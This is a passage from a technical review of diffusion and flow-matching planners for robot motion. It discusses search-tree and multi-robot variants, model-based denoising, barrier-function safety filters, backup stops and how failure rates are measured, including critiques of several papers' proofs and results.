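Haffemayer, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *Warm-Starting Collision-Free Model Predictive Control With Object-Centric Diffusion*, also dropped guidance because it stopped helping once they added their optimizer, and it made results worse at larger time budgets. Their optimizer uses the arm's full dynamics to choose joint torques and treats a minimum distance to every obstacle as a hard constraint. On a real arm, it replanned the next 0.15 seconds of motion 100 times per second, and the diffusion model supplied a new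 trajectory whenever the target changed.

They also compared it with five other planners on 1,350 simulated problems in table, drawer and shelf scenes. Each method could draw ten trajectories per problem, and the best one counted. The new method solved 82, 79 and 83 percent of the problems in the three types of scene, in under 72 milliseconds. PRESTO, cuRobo and RRT-Connect all solved more than 70 percent but took longer. MPD and the optimizer without a learned seed solved fewer than 10 percent. The seed therefore made a large difference to this optimizer, but the full system was only slightly more successful than RRT-Connect, a planner from 2000 that needs no training.

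### Diffusion inside a search tree

An optimizer improves one trajectory at a time and can't back out of a bad route, whereas a search tree keeps its other branches. In Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey (2025), in *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees*, a learned model chooses the actions that grow an RRT. The planner, DiTree, is meant for robots whose dynamics limit how they can move, such as a car that can't turn on the spot. It repeats these steps:

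1. It draws a random state and finds the nearest node in the tree.
2. It gives the network the robot's state at that node, a map of the immediate surroundings and a target. The target is usually the goal and sometimes a random state.
3. The network generates a sequence of actions, and a simulator works out how the robot would move.
4. The network continues from the new position, with a new local map, until the segment is 64 actions long.
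5. The planner adds the segment to the tree if it is collision-free and discards it otherwise.

The planner simulates and checks every segment in the tree, so it is sound to the extent that the simulator, the map and the collision check are accurate. The network takes only nearby obstacles and the direction of the target as input, which lets it work on new maps after training on a single maze.

Hassidof and colleagues prove that DiTree is probabilistically complete if the action sampler has full support, the dynamics are Lipschitz (a small change in state or action changes the motion only a little) and some solution has clearance. Their proof follows the one by Kleinbort and colleagues for RRT, which places a chain of balls along the solution and shows that the tree has a positive probability of getting from each ball to the next. RRT can do so with one random action held for a while, but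 DiTree draws a sequence, and the proof requires every action in it to be close to the one the solution uses. If each of 64 actions were close enough half the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about once in 18 quintillion attempts, which is still enough for the theorem to hold. A well-trained network should do far better, since its actions are not independent and tend toward useful manoeuvres.

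The full-support condition is less secure than it looks. Hassidof and colleagues use flow matching and derive full support from the exact solution of its differential equation. In their experiments, though, they take a single step, because a rough sample now is worth more to the search than a good one later. Suppose the network is perfectly trained. At the start of the process, the noise z carries no information about the data, so the predicted velocity is the mean of the expert actions minus z. One full step then gives

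z + (mean − z) = mean

for every z, and the sampler has no randomness left at all. A real network is imperfect, and the tree still varies the nodes and targets, so DiTree doesn't become deterministic. But the theorem no longer clearly applies. Hassidof and colleagues mention a remedy for other samplers that would work here too, which is to add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the final sample.

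DiTree was tested in 15 scenarios on unfamiliar maps, with 20 trials each and two minutes per trial. The robots were a simulated car and a four-legged "ant" with 29 state variables, controlled through eight joint torques. The table compares DiTree with the tree planners RRT and SST, and with DiTree's network run without a tree and restarted after each failure.

| Test | RRT | SST | Network alone | DiTree |
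|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, average of 15 scenarios | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 73.3% |
| Car, largest map, third scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Car, Corridor scenario | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Ant, average of 15 scenarios | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 35.7% |

Combining the tree and the network helps on average, but in the Corridor scenario it was far worse than using either alone. Most of DiTree's nodes were in places from which the car could no longer reach the goal without a collision, and the planner kept trying to extend them. A probabilistically complete planner would eventually get past these nodes, but 18 of 20 trials ran out of time first. Hassidof and colleagues suggest pruning such nodes.

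The learned actions also made plans easier to execute. A real car followed ten plans from each planner around a sharp corner. It collided eight times when following RRT's plans and never when following DiTree's. Both planners check their paths for collisions, so the difference arose during execution. Hassidof and colleagues attribute it to the expert trajectories, which keep a margin from the walls.

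### Searching over conflicts between robots

A search can also coordinate several diffusion models. Shaoul, Mishani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models*, train a model for one robot at a time and leave the interactions to conflict-based search, a standard method for teams that move on a grid. Their planner, MMD, works as follows:

1. The diffusion model plans for each robot as if it were alone.
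2. The search finds a collision between two robots and makes two copies of the team's plan.
3. In one copy, the first robot must stay out of a sphere around the collision point for a short period. In the other copy, the second robot must.
4. The model replans only the robot with the new constraint.
5. The search continues from the copy with the fewest collisions and stops when it finds a copy with none.

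MMD needs no examples of robots interacting, and one collision doesn't spoil a whole candidate because the search keeps every trajectory that wasn't involved. For comparison, Shaoul and colleagues trained MPD on whole teams. It solved every problem with three robots, did poorly with six and produced no valid plan with nine. MMD solved all 300 problems in the same tests.

The constraint in step 3 is only a guidance cost, so the replanned robot may still enter the sphere. The search then finds the collision again and adds another constraint. It never returns a plan in which it has found a collision, and in the main tests it failed only by exceeding its 60-second limit. A simpler version plans each robot once, in a fixed order, with a penalty for approaching the robots already planned. This version has no search to catch the remaining collisions and sometimes returned colliding plans.

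MMD is not a complete planner, and would not be one even with hard constraints. On a grid, splitting on a conflict loses no solutions, because two robots can't occupy the same place at the same moment, so at least one must give way. MMD's constraint covers a period rather than a moment. If one robot crosses the disputed point at the start of that period and the other crosses at the end, the plan is safe but violates the new constraint in both copies.

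### Denoising without a learned model

Model-based diffusion keeps the denoising procedure but calculates the clean estimate from a cost function and a simulator. At noise level i, the planner draws M candidates around the rescaled noisy trajectory:

yₘ ~ Normal( xᵢ/√ᾱᵢ , 1/ᾱᵢ − 1 )

The second entry is the variance of each coordinate. The planner then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with a lower cost C:

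x̂₀ ≈ Σₘ wₘyₘ / Σₘ wₘ, with wₘ = exp(−C(yₘ)/η)

Here η is a small positive constant. This average replaces the network's clean estimate in the reverse step. The candidates are command sequences that a simulator turns into motions, so each motion respects the robot's dynamics.

If colliding candidates get a weight of zero, the weighted average is undefined whenever every candidate in a batch collides. If one candidate in 10,000 avoids every obstacle, a batch of 128 contains a usable candidate only 1.3 percent of the time.

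He, Shaoul and Li (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, repair the candidates before averaging them. Their planner, MDOC, applies a barrier condition like SafeDiffuser's to the robot's simulated motion, not to the movement of a waypoint between denoising steps. The program approximates the condition by a linear one, a · u ≥ d, on the command u. If the proposed command violates it, the program makes the smallest change that satisfies it:

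u ← u + ( (d − a · u)/‖a‖² ) · a

This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas SafeDiffuser solves an optimization problem. But the program corrects for one obstacle at a time, so in a tight gap, correcting for one wall can push the robot into the other.

MDOC's result may collide even if every candidate is safe, because it is built from the candidates' weighted average. This is unlikely because the candidates are close together by the end of denoising, but He et al. still check each finished trajectory and discard any that aren't feasible.

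For teams of robots, MDOC uses the same conflict-based search as MMD, with the barrier condition in place of the soft penalty. Each setting had ten trials, with a limit of 500 seconds. When robots on an empty map had to swap places across a circle, MDOC planned for 20 robots, while MMD failed beyond 10. MDOC was also 5 to 10 times faster at a comparable amount of search, because it doesn't run a large network at every step. On larger maps, it handled up to 40 robots. On maps with random obstacles, the two had similar success rates, and MDOC didn't always reach 100 percent. Most of its failures there occurred when a robot hit an obstacle and the planner had no valid motion to return.

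The comparison may overstate MDOC's lead. It uses the basic version of MMD, which Shaoul and colleagues had already found to scale poorly. Their best version also penalizes collisions with the other robots' current paths, and replans by adding three steps of noise to the old trajectory and denoising it again. The robots in the main experiments also had the simplest possible dynamics, since the planner set their velocities directly.

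*Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* combines soft and hard constraints for a single robot. Its method, MD-COAS, gives slightly colliding candidates a reduced weight instead of zero, by adding a penalty to the cost:

C + λ·v + (ρ/2)·v²

Here v is the average depth of the violations along the trajectory, with one such term for each kind of constraint. At each denoising step, the planner computes the 90th percentile of v across the candidates. It raises λ and ρ when this value is large and lowers them once it reaches zero.

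MD-COAS also repairs a random share of the candidates with a hard projection. For each convex obstacle that a candidate violates, it draws a plane that separates the obstacle from a region of safe positions, then finds the smallest change to the whole command sequence that puts the robot on the safe side. It adjusts how often it runs this computationally heavy step based on the violations and the computation already used. In random two-dimensional scenes and on a seven-joint arm, it had higher success rates than the planners it was compared with. As with MDOC, the last operation is an average, so the planner still needs a final check.

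### Analytical local scores

*Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (Fatemi, Liang and Fioretto, 2026) removes both the network and the random candidates. Its planner adds up four formulas for each waypoint. One smooths the path, and the others keep the robot away from obstacles, away from other robots and within its speed limit. Each formula depends only on neighbouring waypoints and nearby objects, so the calculation takes little computation even for large teams. The planner planned paths for 300 robots among 100 obstacles in under six seconds.

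The constraint formulas come from the noising process. Imagine spreading probability evenly over the feasible positions and blurring it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Fatemi and colleagues show that for small σ, the gradient of the log-density p at a point x outside the feasible set satisfies approximately

σ² · ∇ log p(x) ≈ P(x) − x

where P(x) is the nearest feasible point. A step of size σ² therefore moves the waypoint straight to the edge of the obstacle. At low noise, the method is close to projection, or to an optimizer like CHOMP with an added random element.

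The analytical method also depends on its starting trajectory. A learned diffusion planner chooses its route at high noise levels, where even distant waypoints have to be consistent with each other. The analytical method uses only neighbouring waypoints, on the theoretical grounds that more distant ones have negligible direct influence when the noise is small. It can't be expected to choose a route in the same way, so it begins with a coarse path from start to goal. If that path runs into the closed end of a C-shaped wall, each waypoint moves to its nearest free position, and nothing in the formulas moves the path as a whole around the wall. For hard scenes, a classical search would be an obvious source of the coarse path.

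### The case for leaving diffusion out

Sampling-based planners became much faster while researchers were developing diffusion planners. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) uses processor instructions that perform the same calculation on several numbers at once, so its planner can check several positions along a segment together. The planner solves arm problems in microseconds to milliseconds without a GPU. *pRRTC* (2025) runs RRT-Connect in parallel on a GPU. A planner that takes one millisecond could run six times before DiffusionSeeder's network produces its first seeds.

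This is a serious objection because speed was the main advantage of learned seeds when the map was complete. The comparisons above used slower classical planners. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, for example, the sampling-based planner BIT* solved 61.1 percent of the problems with a complete map, while cuRobo, another planner that isn't learned, solved 99.8 percent. How good a diffusion planner looks can therefore depend on which of these it is compared with. A fair test would give both planners the same map, the same amount of time and a current implementation, and would include the time needed to smooth the classical planner's jagged path.

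Classical planners also supplied the training data. DiffusionSeeder and PRESTO learned from cuRobo's solutions, MPD from RRT-Connect's, and the predictive controller from RRT paths refined by an optimizer. Each model therefore trained only on problems that a classical planner could already solve. The model may solve new problems faster, but engineers who have the planner and a complete map could use the planner instead, without collecting new examples when the robot or the type of scene changes.

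Robot teams are harder for classical planners because the number of possible joint motions grows so quickly with each added robot. Amiri and colleagues still did well without a learned model. On one map with 12 robots, their planner GlobMP, which also checks its curves at every instant, solved 8 of 10 instances, while the first plan from every competing planner failed. With only ten instances, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The comparison also counts only first plans, so planners that can draw many candidates might have done better with a larger batch.

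### Where learned trajectories still help

The argument against diffusion depends on having a complete map, but robots often have only a camera. When Huang and colleagues gave cuRobo and DiffusionSeeder a single depth image, cuRobo solved 77.9 percent of the problems, and DiffusionSeeder solved more in a fraction of the time. DiffusionSeeder's training paths avoided every obstacle in the scene, including those hidden from the camera, so the network could learn where hidden obstacles usually are. In a study of one scene from 50 camera positions, the two planners performed about equally when the view was mostly clear, but DiffusionSeeder did better when much of the scene was hidden.

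The same happened on a real arm, where DiffusionSeeder avoided collisions in all five trials for six of the seven scenes, while cuRobo did so for four. All of cuRobo's failures involved obstacles that the camera couldn't fully see. A sound planner gives little protection here because it checks for collisions against the same incomplete map. But DiffusionSeeder only makes a good guess at what is hidden, and it failed in a scene where an artificial tree didn't fit in the camera image.

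Some tasks also have no explicit objective function. In a warehouse, people may want robots to follow the traffic patterns that workers already use. Shaoul and colleagues tested this with maps on which the example trajectories follow a rule, such as driving counter-clockwise around a central block or pausing at one of 16 drop-off points. They compared MMD with a grid planner weighted to favor the routes in the examples. On the counter-clockwise map, this weighting made the grid planner follow the rule more often but solve fewer problems. On the maps with more complex rules, the grid planner found collision-free paths but had trouble following the rules, and MMD did much better.

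Following such rules can make a planner look worse by other measures. On a map with two narrow corridors, He and colleagues found that MMD's paths averaged 3.9 units in length and MDOC's 2.8, because MMD sent all six robots through a corridor while MDOC sent most of them around the outside. In Shaoul and colleagues' version of the map, however, the examples show robots using a corridor, so the shorter paths are better only if that rule doesn't matter. An engineer could write down a rule this simple, so the case for learning from examples is stronger for tasks whose rules people can demonstrate but not easily state.

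Classical planners can also fail when a robot's dynamics are complicated. RRT and SST failed in every trial with the four-legged ant because random joint torques rarely make it walk. DiTree's network had learned from examples how to make the ant walk, which left its search only the task of finding a route, but DiTree still succeeded in just 35.7 percent of trials.

Long tasks can be split up in a similar way. Shaoul and colleagues trained separate models on small maps, then combined them to plan across larger maps of up to three by three tiles. Their method denoises a robot's trajectories for successive tiles in parallel and forces each to start where the previous one ends. The resulting long trajectories followed each tile's rule without training on the large map. The models were given the order of the tiles, which a classical search could choose in a real warehouse.

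## From a safe plan to safe execution

A collision check on a plan covers only the planned curve, but the robot's actual motion also depends on its motors, its controller and whatever else is moving nearby. In a maze test by Amiri and colleagues, all of one diffusion planner's plans were safe, but all of its rollouts failed. To prevent such failures, several planners now constrain the motion itself, usually by limiting how fast the robot may approach an obstacle.

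### Why a rollout leaves its plan

A diffusion planner's training loss doesn't require its trajectories to obey the robot's dynamics. Small position errors can imply impossible accelerations. If waypoints are 0.1 seconds apart and each has an independent error of 1 cm, the implied acceleration is off by about 2.4 m/s². At 0.02 seconds apart, the error is about 61 m/s², six times gravity. The robot can't follow such a plan exactly, so its controller follows a smoother path that nobody has checked for collisions.

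One remedy is to build the dynamics into the plan, as Giaretta and colleagues did with a fitted linear model in their maze tests. They cite DDAT, a 2025 method by Bouvier and colleagues for generating trajectories that the robot's dynamics allow. Because a fitted model is only approximate, the rollout can still differ from the plan.

Controllers also lag behind the plan. Suppose a robot follows a point moving at 1 m/s and sets its velocity to 5 m/s for each metre of position error. On a straight line it trails the point by 20 cm, which is harmless. At a right-angled corner, it starts turning before it reaches the corner and strays up to 7 cm to the inside, so a plan with only 5 cm of clearance there ends in a collision.

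Frequent replanning reduces these errors but can add another when successive plans disagree. Suppose a robot drives toward a post and generates a new plan twice a second. If the plans alternate between passing the post on the left and on the right, the sideways movements cancel and the robot keeps heading for the post, even though every plan was collision-free when the robot received it. Amiri and colleagues measured such disagreements on a two-armed humanoid controlled by large learned policies. The robot received a new sequence of joint targets about every half second, and successive sequences differed by up to 0.5 radians. With the arm stretched out 0.6 m, a difference of that size at the shoulder would move the hand by 30 cm.

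A plan that avoids moving objects depends on a forecast of where they will be. If the forecast is based on a cyclist continuing at 4 m/s but the cyclist stops, the predicted position is off by 8 m two seconds later. A path meant to pass behind the cyclist may then hit them.

### Measuring the gap

Jang and colleagues ran 100 rollouts per method and recorded separately whether the plans and the executed motion satisfied the constraints. They tested the hopping robot, a small race car on a track called Budapest, and a wheeled robot in a simulated warehouse. Three of the methods, SafeDiffuser, SafeFM and SafeFlowMatcher, apply barrier conditions to whole trajectories during sampling. The fourth, SafeStreamingFlow, is the new method. Plans from all four methods passed the safety test in all three settings.

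| Method | Hopper: violation rate | Race car: violation rate | Race car: success | Warehouse: violation rate | Warehouse: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 85% | 80% | 0% | 19% | 34% |
| SafeFM | 60% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 37% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 99% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 38% |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 0% | 20% | 73% | 1% | 51% |

The gap was largest for the hopper, which can't correct its height while it is in the air. The paper's text gives a range of 46 to 85 percent for the older methods for the hopper, which doesn't match its table. On the race track, SafeFM and SafeFlowMatcher had no violations but never reached the goal, so a low violation rate is not very informative without a success rate. Two classical planners, RRT* and A*, had no violations in the warehouse and success rates of 56 and 41 percent, respectively.

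Enforcing a constraint on the plan can even make the rollout worse. In the roomier of the two mazes that Giaretta and colleagues tested, the ball spent an average of 46 time steps inside the added obstacles when it followed plans from the unconstrained Diffuser. The average was 66 with the robust version of SafeDiffuser, even though all of its plans were safe, and 0.45 with DiRecT.

Planning errors and execution errors are harder to separate on real robots. Amiri and colleagues had twelve small wheeled robots change places around a virtual cross-shaped obstacle, with one run per method. No robots overlapped the cross with GlobMP's plan, six did with DiRecT's, and all twelve did with each of two other planners. But no competing planner produced a valid first plan more than half the time on this map with nine or more robots, so some of these robots may have accurately followed plans that went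 through the obstacle.

### Too fast to stop

A robot can be certain to crash before it touches anything. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 100/10 = 10 m to stop. If it is 6 m from a wall, its position passes a collision check, but even with the brakes fully on it hits the wall at √(100 − 2 · 5 · 6) = 6.3 m/s.

A test for safe execution therefore has to include speed. For a car driving straight at a wall, a suitable barrier function is

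h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed toward it and a the hardest possible braking. It measures the distance left over after an emergency stop. Here it is 6 − 10 = −4 m, so the car's state is unsafe although the car hasn't hit anything.

To keep h from becoming negative, the car has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

at every moment, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = k · h for a positive constant k. Then h can shrink no faster than e^(−kt), so if it starts positive, it stays positive.

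The condition becomes a limit on the accelerator and brake. Let u be the commanded acceleration, negative for braking. Since d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u,

dh/dt = −v − v · u/a

and the condition becomes

u ≤ a · (k · h/v − 1)

With k = 1 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s gets these limits:

| Distance to wall | h | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
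| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |
| 6 m | −4 m | −7 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver |

A safety filter applies such a limit between the planner and the motors. It takes the planned command and finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition:

minimize ‖u − u_planned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and the robot's own limits

Far from the wall, the filter passes the planned command unchanged. At 15 m, it replaces the command to keep going with gentle braking. When the robot can also steer and has several obstacles to avoid, the filter has one condition for each obstacle and usually solves a small quadratic program.

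In this example, the filter always has a solution if the car starts with h ≥ 0, because full braking makes dh/dt exactly zero, which satisfies the condition. The filter is therefore recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a solution now and the robot applies it, the filter will also have one at the next step. A guarantee of safety over time depends on this property.

### Physical time and denoising time

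SafeDiffuser applies a condition of the same form to the movement of each waypoint between denoising steps, which the robot never carries out. The condition doesn't limit the robot's motion from one waypoint to the next.

In the braking example, a plan could place waypoints 1 m apart every 0.1 seconds, reach a point 1 m from the wall, and stay there for the rest of the plan. Every waypoint is outside the wall and can stay outside it throughout denoising. But the plan requires the car to stop instantly from 10 m/s. A barrier condition in physical time, with speed included in h, would have required the car to start braking much earlier.

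### Slowing down along the planned path

*PC-Diffuser*, published in March 2026, applies a barrier condition in physical time to a diffusion planner for cars. The underlying model generates trajectories for the car and its neighbours together. At each denoising step, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the clean estimate of all the trajectories.
2. A tracking controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow the car's waypoints, and a simple model of a steered vehicle predicts the resulting motion.
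3. A filter keeps the steering but changes the speed, by as little as possible, until the barrier condition holds for every neighbour that comes close.
4. The method adds noise to the corrected trajectory, and denoising continues from there.

When denoising ends, the car executes the first action and plans again. The method therefore aims to certify a simulated rollout rather than a list of waypoints.

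Changing only the speed keeps the car on a path that is likely under the model. In one test scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. It swerved into the oncoming lane with a filter that could also steer, but waited and then turned with *PC-Diffuser*. However, a speed-only filter can't steer around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s reaches an obstacle 6 m away in 0.6 seconds. In that time, a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² would move it 0.9 m, which might be enough to miss a pedestrian.

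The tests used nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic, in which simulated cars react to the planner's car. *PC-Diffuser* takes a standard set of scenarios and keeps the 68 in which the original planner collided.

| Method | Collision rate | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Gradient guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, best version | 78.6% | 0.15 |
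| Optimizer with barrier conditions | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| *PC-Diffuser*, one correction at the end | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| *PC-Diffuser* | 10.3% | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement comes from the filter, since a single correction at the end prevents most of the collisions. When the researchers replaced the vehicle model with a method that only adjusted progress along the path, the collision rate rose to 21.3 percent. They attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that crowd the planner's car from all sides.

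The scenarios were selected because the original planner had failed in them, so the table doesn't show whether the filter causes new collisions elsewhere. The overall driving score, which penalizes at-fault collisions, rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the full standard set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder one. This suggests that the filter caused few, if any, new collisions. But the method produces only two plans per second, and a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between plans.

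The proof is weaker than the results. In *PC-Diffuser*, h is the clearance between two cars minus a safety margin, and it doesn't include the braking distance. The rate of change of h is c · v, where c depends on the geometry and v is the car's speed, so the filter needs a speed that satisfies

c · v ≥ −α(h)

According to the theorem, such a speed always exists, because v = 0 satisfies the condition. This is true only if the car can stop instantly and its neighbours stand still. Stopping from 10 m/s within 0.1 seconds would require braking at 100 m/s². The formula also omits the neighbours' speeds, so if one is approaching at 10 m/s, the clearance shrinks by 10 metres each second even when v = 0.

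The implementation seems to allow for this. Its solver can relax the barrier condition when necessary, and the researchers plot how often it does. The solver does this less often as denoising proceeds, but according to the theorem, it should never need to.

### Generating the plan while the robot moves

Another way to keep plan and rollout together is to make each sampling step a step of the motion. Jang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with SafeStreamingFlow. Ordinary flow matching follows a learned velocity from noise to a finished trajectory, so its time variable has no physical meaning. SafeStreamingFlow starts at the robot's actual state x and follows a learned velocity F through physical time:

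x(next) = x + Δt · F(x, t, start, goal)

The network F is trained on points near a demonstrated trajectory to predict the demonstrated motion plus a correction toward the demonstration. If the robot drifts a little, the next prediction should bring it back.

The first networks predicted the robot's next position by extrapolating from its velocity, which is quite accurate but doesn't require learning how to reach the goal. Jang and colleagues prevented this by splitting the network in two. One part predicts the next position without receiving the velocity as input, and the other then predicts the next velocity.

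A controller turns each prediction into a command, and a safety filter corrects the command before the robot executes it. Because only executed steps need filtering, SafeStreamingFlow needs 512 small optimizations for a 512-step trajectory in the warehouse. The older methods used 256 sampling steps, so correcting every waypoint at every sampling step takes about 131,000. On the hopper, SafeStreamingFlow took about 7 milliseconds per action, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser.

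SafeStreamingFlow can also generate a full trajectory from its own model before the robot moves. It ran this way on the race track, where the executed motion violated the constraints in 20 percent of rollouts even though the plans had satisfied them. In the warehouse, using the robot's measured state at each step reduced the violation rate from 7 to 1 percent, and the one remaining violation occurred after the planned motion had ended.

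The filter checks only slightly ahead, so it can stop the robot from hitting a wall but can't detect that a corridor is a dead end. The method also lacks an advantage of ordinary diffusion planners, which revise the whole route together. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs richer demonstrations than conventional flow matching, and they tested it only in simulation.

### Planning through a simulator

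The filters described so far need a formula for how commands change the barrier function. For a legged robot whose foot keeps striking the ground, a usable formula may not exist. The method in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, October 2026) needs only a simulator that takes a sequence of commands and returns the resulting motion.

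Their diffusion model generates commands, not positions, so the simulated motion always obeys the simulator's dynamics. Denoising stops partway, once the model has settled on one general kind of motion. The method then approximates the remaining uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution and searches within it:

1. It draws a batch of command sequences.
2. It simulates each one and computes a cost.
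3. It moves the distribution toward the best sequences and repeats.

The cost includes terms for reaching the goal and for smooth commands, a penalty for straying from the diffusion model's prediction, and a large penalty for breaking the barrier condition. For motion in discrete steps, this condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

with γ between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use γ = 0.5, so the robot may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step.

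They tested the method on a hopper with a ceiling of 1.8 m, replanning after every action. Averaged over five random seeds, the violation rate was 6.8 percent for Diffuser, 12.4 percent for SafeDiffuser and zero for the new method. These rates are much lower than those Jang and colleagues found, probably because the two studies count violations differently. The new method scored slightly lower than Diffuser on the task, 0.48 compared with 0.51, because the hopper couldn't leap as high. The new method took about half as long as Diffuser on a 12-core processor, but 1.5 times as long without parallel computation.

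The search stage lowered the violation rate, which was 13.2 percent for the diffusion model's prediction alone. But the method doesn't rule out violations, because the barrier condition is only a penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is safe if an ideal solution satisfies the condition with a margin and the total approximation error is small enough.

Engineers would struggle to verify that condition for a real robot, because it depends on how strongly the dynamics magnify errors. If each step can enlarge an error by 10 percent, an error present after step 1 can be 19 times as large after step 32. The planner in these tests could also simulate the same system on which it was evaluated. A real robot differs from its simulator, so the robot could still deviate from the plan.

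### When no safe command exists

Barrier-based safety guarantees usually hold only if the filter finds a solution at every step. The theorem that Jang and colleagues use has this condition, and they state that they have not established recursive feasibility for their barriers. In their largest maze, the filter occasionally found no solution, and a few rollouts violated the constraint.

The filter can have no solution even when the robot could still stop safely. Suppose an engineer leaves the braking distance out of h and limits a car's speed to k times its distance from a wall. With k = 1 per second, a car 10 m from the wall may travel at 10 m/s. A metre later the limit is 9 m/s, so the car has to brake at about 10 m/s². If it can brake at only 5 m/s², the filter has no solution, although full braking from 10 m would stop the car just at the wall.

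This rule requires a braking rate of k · v, so k = 0.5 would be low enough for speeds up to 10 m/s. The car would then have to start braking 20 m from the wall instead of 10. A smaller k makes the condition feasible again but slows the robot near obstacles. With several obstacles, each condition may be feasible on its own even though no single command satisfies them all.

### Keeping a way to stop

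Backup manoeuvres address the feasibility problem. Before the robot follows a new plan, a program checks for collisions in the part the robot will execute before the next plan arrives and in an emergency stop from the end of that part. If both are clear, the robot proceeds and stores the stop. If the next plan fails the check, the robot carries out the stored stop. The robot therefore always has a checked stop available, provided that it had one at the start.

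A car that replans every half second at 10 m/s drives 5 m between plans and needs another 10 m to brake, so 15 m must be clear. This safety argument holds however bad the learned planner is. PACS (Römer and colleagues, 2026) and RAIL (Jung and colleagues, 2025) apply this kind of check to learned robot policies using reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach.

The argument also requires that nothing can move into the stopping path unexpectedly. During the half second of driving and two seconds of braking, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 3.75 m in any direction. In a crowd, the areas people could reach may cover the whole road, and the robot then has to stay where it is. *PC-Diffuser* raises the further objection that emergency braking can itself be dangerous in dense traffic.

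A predictive safety filter, such as the one Wabersich and Zeilinger described in 2021, is more flexible because it searches for a way to reach safety, which could be a swerve or a gradual stop. At each step, it looks for the command closest to the planned one that can still be followed by a sequence of commands leading to a known safe state. Jang and colleagues point out that this means solving a problem over the whole horizon at every step, while a barrier filter solves a much smaller one.

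Engineers can also compute in advance which states are safe, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a car described by five variables has 10 billion states, and a seven-joint arm described by 14 variables (a position and a velocity for each joint) has 10²⁸.

### Safe but stuck

A robot can satisfy most collision constraints by standing still. If the planned path runs through a parked car, a filter that changes only the robot's speed keeps it stopped in front of the car until the planner chooses another route. Two robots that meet in a corridor can wait for each other indefinitely.

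Unnecessary constraints make this more likely. *PC-Diffuser* applies the barrier condition only to neighbours whose predicted paths come close enough to the car's own. When the researchers applied it to every neighbour, including cars in the oncoming lane, the driving score in the 68 difficult scenarios fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and the collision rate didn't improve.

A filter can also push the robot into situations that are rare in the model's training data. If that data shows cars keeping up with traffic and the filter stops the car in the middle of a junction, the next plan starts from such a state and may be worse. The filter then has to intervene again. Correcting the trajectory during denoising reduces this problem because the model can adjust the rest of the plan to fit the correction.

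The humanoid tests by Amiri and colleagues show that a filter can also improve task performance. Their program replaced each sequence of joint targets with a nearby smooth curve that satisfied the constraints. The success rate stayed the same or rose on all four tasks, with 9 or 10 trials per condition, and the robot completed the handover task every time. But most of the policies' failures came from unfamiliar observations, which a constraint on the motion can't detect.

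### What the filter has to know

A filter computes h from a measured distance, a measured speed and an assumed braking rate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a filter that assumes 5 m/s² may let the car reach a point 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the car will hit the wall at 6.3 m/s. Even on a dry road, a 0.2-second delay before the brakes act uses up 2 m, so the car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

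Limited sight restricts speed in the same way. If a parked van hides everything more than 6 m ahead, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² must stay below √(2 · 5 · 6) = 7.7 m/s to be able to stop for a stationary object behind the van. A filter that treats unseen space as free doesn't apply this limit.

Errors in a learned forecast can disable a filter. *PC-Diffuser* uses the diffusion model's own predictions to decide which neighbours need a barrier condition. If the model wrongly predicts that a car will stay in its lane, the filter may impose no condition for that car until a later plan corrects the forecast.

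On the humanoid, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 chose the constraints from camera images and a task description, and a separate program enforced them. Amiri and colleagues note that a wrong choice can't make the resulting curve violate the chosen constraints. But the model can leave out a necessary constraint, and the program would then certify a motion that runs into the omitted obstacle.

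## Measuring and bounding how often learned planners fail

Every guarantee described so far depends on conditions, such as an accurate map, a correct braking rate or a solver that finds a solution. Some of these conditions will sometimes fail on a real robot, and the only way to learn how often the robot then hits something is to count the collisions.

A failure rate is the share of situations, drawn from a stated population, in which the robot fails, and it means little without that population. If an arm collides in 1 percent of tabletop scenes and 20 percent of shelf scenes, its failure rate is 2.9 percent in a kitchen where one task in ten involves a shelf and the rest a tabletop, and 10.5 percent where half involve a shelf. The definition of failure matters just as much, because a robot that avoids every collision but never reaches its goal has failed only if the definition includes not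 reaching the goal.

The guarantee in GlobMP's theorem applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, however unusual, but the theorem doesn't establish how often those assumptions hold. If the map is wrong in 2 percent of scenes, up to 2 percent of runs may end in a collision even though the theorem is true. A measured failure rate includes errors from every source, but it applies only to situations like those in the test.

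### No failures in 100 trials

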